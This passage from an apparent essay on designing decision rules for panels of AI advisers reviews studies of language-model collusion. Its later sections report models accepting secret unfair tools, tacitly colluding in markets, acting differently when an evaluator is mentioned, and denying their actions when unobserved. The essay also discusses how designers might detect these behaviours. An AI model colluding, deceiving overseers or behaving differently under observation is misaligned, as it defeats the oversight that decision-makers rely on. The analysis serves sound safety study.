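The best resilient rule depends on what each adviser wants, which is harder to find out for an AI system than for a human expert. An AI system's preferences can come from its provider, its training or its instructions. Bergemann and colleagues stress that nobody directly chooses most of these preferences. They emerge while a model learns to predict text, and later training modifies them in complicated ways.

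Bergemann and colleagues also offer a more modest reading, in which "preference" is only shorthand for coherent choices. This reading is enough for the theorems, as long as the advisers behave the same way when the mediator uses the rule as they did when the designer tested it.

Some rules require much less knowledge than others. For example, one rule approves a grant unless at least four of the five reviewers report state B. A group that wants rejection in another state needs four members to report B falsely, and a group that wants approval in B needs two members not to report it. The rule is therefore k-resilient for every k if at most three reviewers want rejection in any state other than B and at most one wants approval in B.

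If the director knows that two reviewers are lenient and two are strict, both conditions hold whatever the fifth one wants. The fifth can therefore be a model whose preferences she knows nothing about, and she still gets 0.5. She cannot safely include two copies of that model, because if it wanted bad grants funded, the copies could together withhold two reports of B.

AI advisers also have information that the designer cannot see. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) points out that each agent works from its own context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once, and may not reveal its actual reasoning. The designer can remove some of the differences in what the advisers know by giving them all the same documents, which brings the panel closer to the case of fully informed advisers.

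The mediator may still not know what each model can work out from the documents. In Bergemann and colleagues' framework, agents can pretend to be less capable than they are, but not more capable. An adviser that knows the state can therefore claim that it cannot tell, and a mediator that punished this answer would also punish advisers that really cannot tell.

### Language models as senders

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in the one-adviser game used earlier for budgets. In this game, the state is the decision-maker's ideal number between 0 and 1, and the adviser always wants a number that is b higher. The models sent almost 40,000 messages.

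When b is 0.12, the most informative equilibrium lets the adviser say only whether the state is above or below 0.26. The models revealed far more, usually by reporting the true state plus b, so a state of 0.40 became 0.52. On a scale where 1 means full revelation, their messages averaged 0.82, compared with 0.18 in equilibrium. The 0.82 average excludes Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format too often. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff rather than to be honest made almost no difference.

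A decision-maker who knows b can subtract it and recover the state exactly. This is not an equilibrium, because once she subtracts 0.12, the adviser does better to add 0.24. But the models never faced a decision-maker who responded to them this way. The researchers fitted her response to the messages afterwards, and against that response, transparent exaggeration served the adviser better than the equilibrium strategy, with an average squared loss of about 0.014 compared with 0.050. The experiment therefore shows that models reveal a great deal when they have nothing to gain from vagueness.

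Some of the models could play more strategically when prompted. When the researchers told the models how many intervals the equilibrium has, but not where the boundaries lie, the four reasoning models named a correct interval in 20 to 99 percent of their messages, depending on the model and on b. The other four almost never did.

Laboratory experiments with people have had similar results. Hasani Balyani and colleagues review studies, such as a 2006 one by Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang, in which human advisers reveal less as their interests diverge from the decision-maker's, but still more than the theory predicts. Both people and language models may therefore be more useful advisers than the equilibrium results suggest. However, each of these experiments had only one adviser, so they do not test whether several advisers would agree on a lie.

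The models also only read about their payoffs, and nobody trained them on the results. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite simulations by Daniele Condorelli and Massimiliano Furlan in which agents that did learn from their payoffs tended to communicate less as their bias grew. The models' candour may therefore not survive training that rewards an adviser for getting its way.

### Offers to collude

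Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, studied whether models join a pact when offered one. Four agents play either Liar's Bar, a bluffing card game, or Cleanup, a resource-sharing game. One agent is offered a secret tool, which is either a private channel to a partner or private strategic hints. If it accepts, it chooses a partner, and the tool works only if the partner also agrees. The standard offer describes the tool as secret and unfair to the other players, and refusing carries no penalty.

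Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98 percent of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused, but they often accepted the same tools when the offer described the tools neutrally instead of calling them unfair. Zeng and Rudzicz then tested four newer models in Liar's Bar, with 50 offers for each entry in the table.

| Model | Channel, described as unfair | Hints, described as unfair | Channel, neutral wording | Hints, neutral wording |
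|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the unfair hints fell from 100 to 14 percent, though it still accepted the channel every time. A small change in wording may therefore invalidate a designer's classification of a model as unwilling to collude or as having certain preferences.

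Pacts changed how the games went. In Liar's Bar, colluders with a private channel challenged other players' claims 31 percent of the time instead of 98 percent, and tripled their scores. These results come from small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Collusion also requires a partner that agrees to it. GPT-4.1 accepted the unfair hints every time, but only 3 percent of its offers led to an alliance, because it nearly always invited Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused. Similarly, one adviser on a panel that reliably refuses to collude can block any lie that requires its report.

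The experiment probably overstates how readily advisers would collude, because the agents were given a ready-made tool and were competing for points in Liar's Bar, a game that involves bluffing. An adviser instructed to help the decision-maker might behave differently. But the experiment does show that describing a pact as unfair is a weak safeguard, since anyone who wants to recruit an adviser can leave that description out.

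Models can also collude without any offer. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026), language models ran competing firms and repeatedly chose how much to produce and invest. Each model saw its own past choices, total production, prices and profits, but could not communicate with the others. When two models faced each other, they kept production low and prices well above the competitive level. They competed effectively against programmed opponents, so poor play alone does not explain the high prices. In markets with several firms, making the largest ones always choose their most profitable response was enough to restore competitive prices. Other research has shown that language models can communicate covertly through ordinary-looking text.

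Human reviewers collude too. In 2021 the computer scientist Michael Littman described rings of researchers who arranged to review one another's conference papers and recommend acceptance. Such a ring works only if its members can find one another and expect the favour to be returned, but copies of a model can collude without either condition.

### The case that AI advisers are easier to control

The designer can question AI advisers in complete isolation from one another. Human reviewers can call each other after reading an application, but AI models can't communicate unless the designer or their providers give them a way to do so. Isolation rules out agreements that advisers make once they know the state.

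Plain k-resilience also covers those pacts, so isolation and a resilient rule partly duplicate each other. Isolation does not rule out standing agreements made before the case arrived, so the director still has reason to prefer a rule that gives one camp everything it wants.

An AI adviser that starts each conversation without memory cannot reward a partner for past help or punish a betrayal, which removes another support for collusion. In Deshpande and Jacobson's markets, the models used feedback from earlier rounds to adjust to one another. An adviser that never learns what the others reported or what the decision-maker did lacks this feedback.

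Asking the same model repeatedly can reduce random error. If a model has an 80 percent chance of answering a particular question correctly each time, the majority of three independent answers is right about 90 percent of the time. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that answers drawn independently from one model showed no detectable tendency to be right or wrong together across questions. That tendency did appear when all the questions in one run shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt, so the designer should change both between queries. Repetition does not correct lies or mistakes that the model makes every time.

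The designer's most unusual power is setting an AI adviser's rewards. She can make rewards and penalties as large as she likes, so even rare checks are effective. Suppose a successful lie is worth M to an adviser, and one case in a hundred is a test to which the designer already knows the answer. A penalty of 99M for a false report on a test case makes lying unprofitable on average, but few human experts would accept a contract with such a large penalty.

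Like any payment based on a verified state, the penalty deters joint lies as well as individual ones. But a reward or penalty changes a model's behaviour only through training, so a designer who rents a trained model from another company may be unable to deter lies this way.

The advisers must also be unable to recognise the tests. In Zeng and Rudzicz's experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 always accepted the neutrally described channel when the prompt did not mention an outside evaluator, and always refused it when the prompt did, even if the evaluator could not see the decision. A designer who tested it openly would have concluded that it does not collude.

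The mediator should also rely on system records rather than what the advisers tell her. In a follow-up, the researchers asked models that had accepted a tool whether they had done so. Claude Opus 5 never denied it. When the observer could see only the model's answer, Claude Sonnet 5 denied it every time and the two OpenAI models sometimes did. Denials were rare when the observer could check the record.

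### The case that they are harder to control

Isolating advisers prevents collusion that depends on communication, but copies of the same AI can coordinate without talking because they respond to the same case in the same way. This also weakens peer scoring, which relies on each adviser being unsure what the others will report. A copy can often predict another copy's report by working out its own.

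An AI adviser that has no memory of past conversations still retains in its weights what it learned in training. If developers train several advisers together on the results of many cases, training becomes a repeated game in which the advisers can learn to support one another's reports. Training each adviser separately avoids this, but the designer can require it only if she controls the training or can verify how the providers did it.

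Fake identities are a larger problem with AI than with people. Someone who posts reviews under six names normally has to write six reviews and make them look like the work of six people. With a language model, this takes almost no effort. If five honest advisers report on an open platform, a newcomer needs only six accounts to hold a majority. When one person can keep adding advisers, the mediator cannot safely assume any limit on coalition size, so the platform has to limit who can join or count owners instead of accounts.

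Counting owners may still not be enough, because different companies can sell what is essentially the same model. Kim and colleagues found that a model sold by Google and one sold by a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no public statement connecting the two. When two advisers' wrong answers match this closely, a mediator has good reason to count them as one until their providers explain the match. This check catches only undisguised copies, since an owner could instruct each copy to make different mistakes on unimportant questions and to agree only when the decision matters.

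Whether collusion is harder to prevent among AI advisers than among human experts depends mostly on who assembles the panel. A hospital that runs four separately developed models on its own computers can isolate them, erase their memories and slip in test cases. It probably has less to fear from collusion than it would with four human consultants who meet at conferences. A review site that accepts reports from anyone has almost none of these powers. It cannot see which accounts run the same model, what instructions they have or whether they share a memory, so it would probably find collusion harder to prevent among AI advisers than among people.
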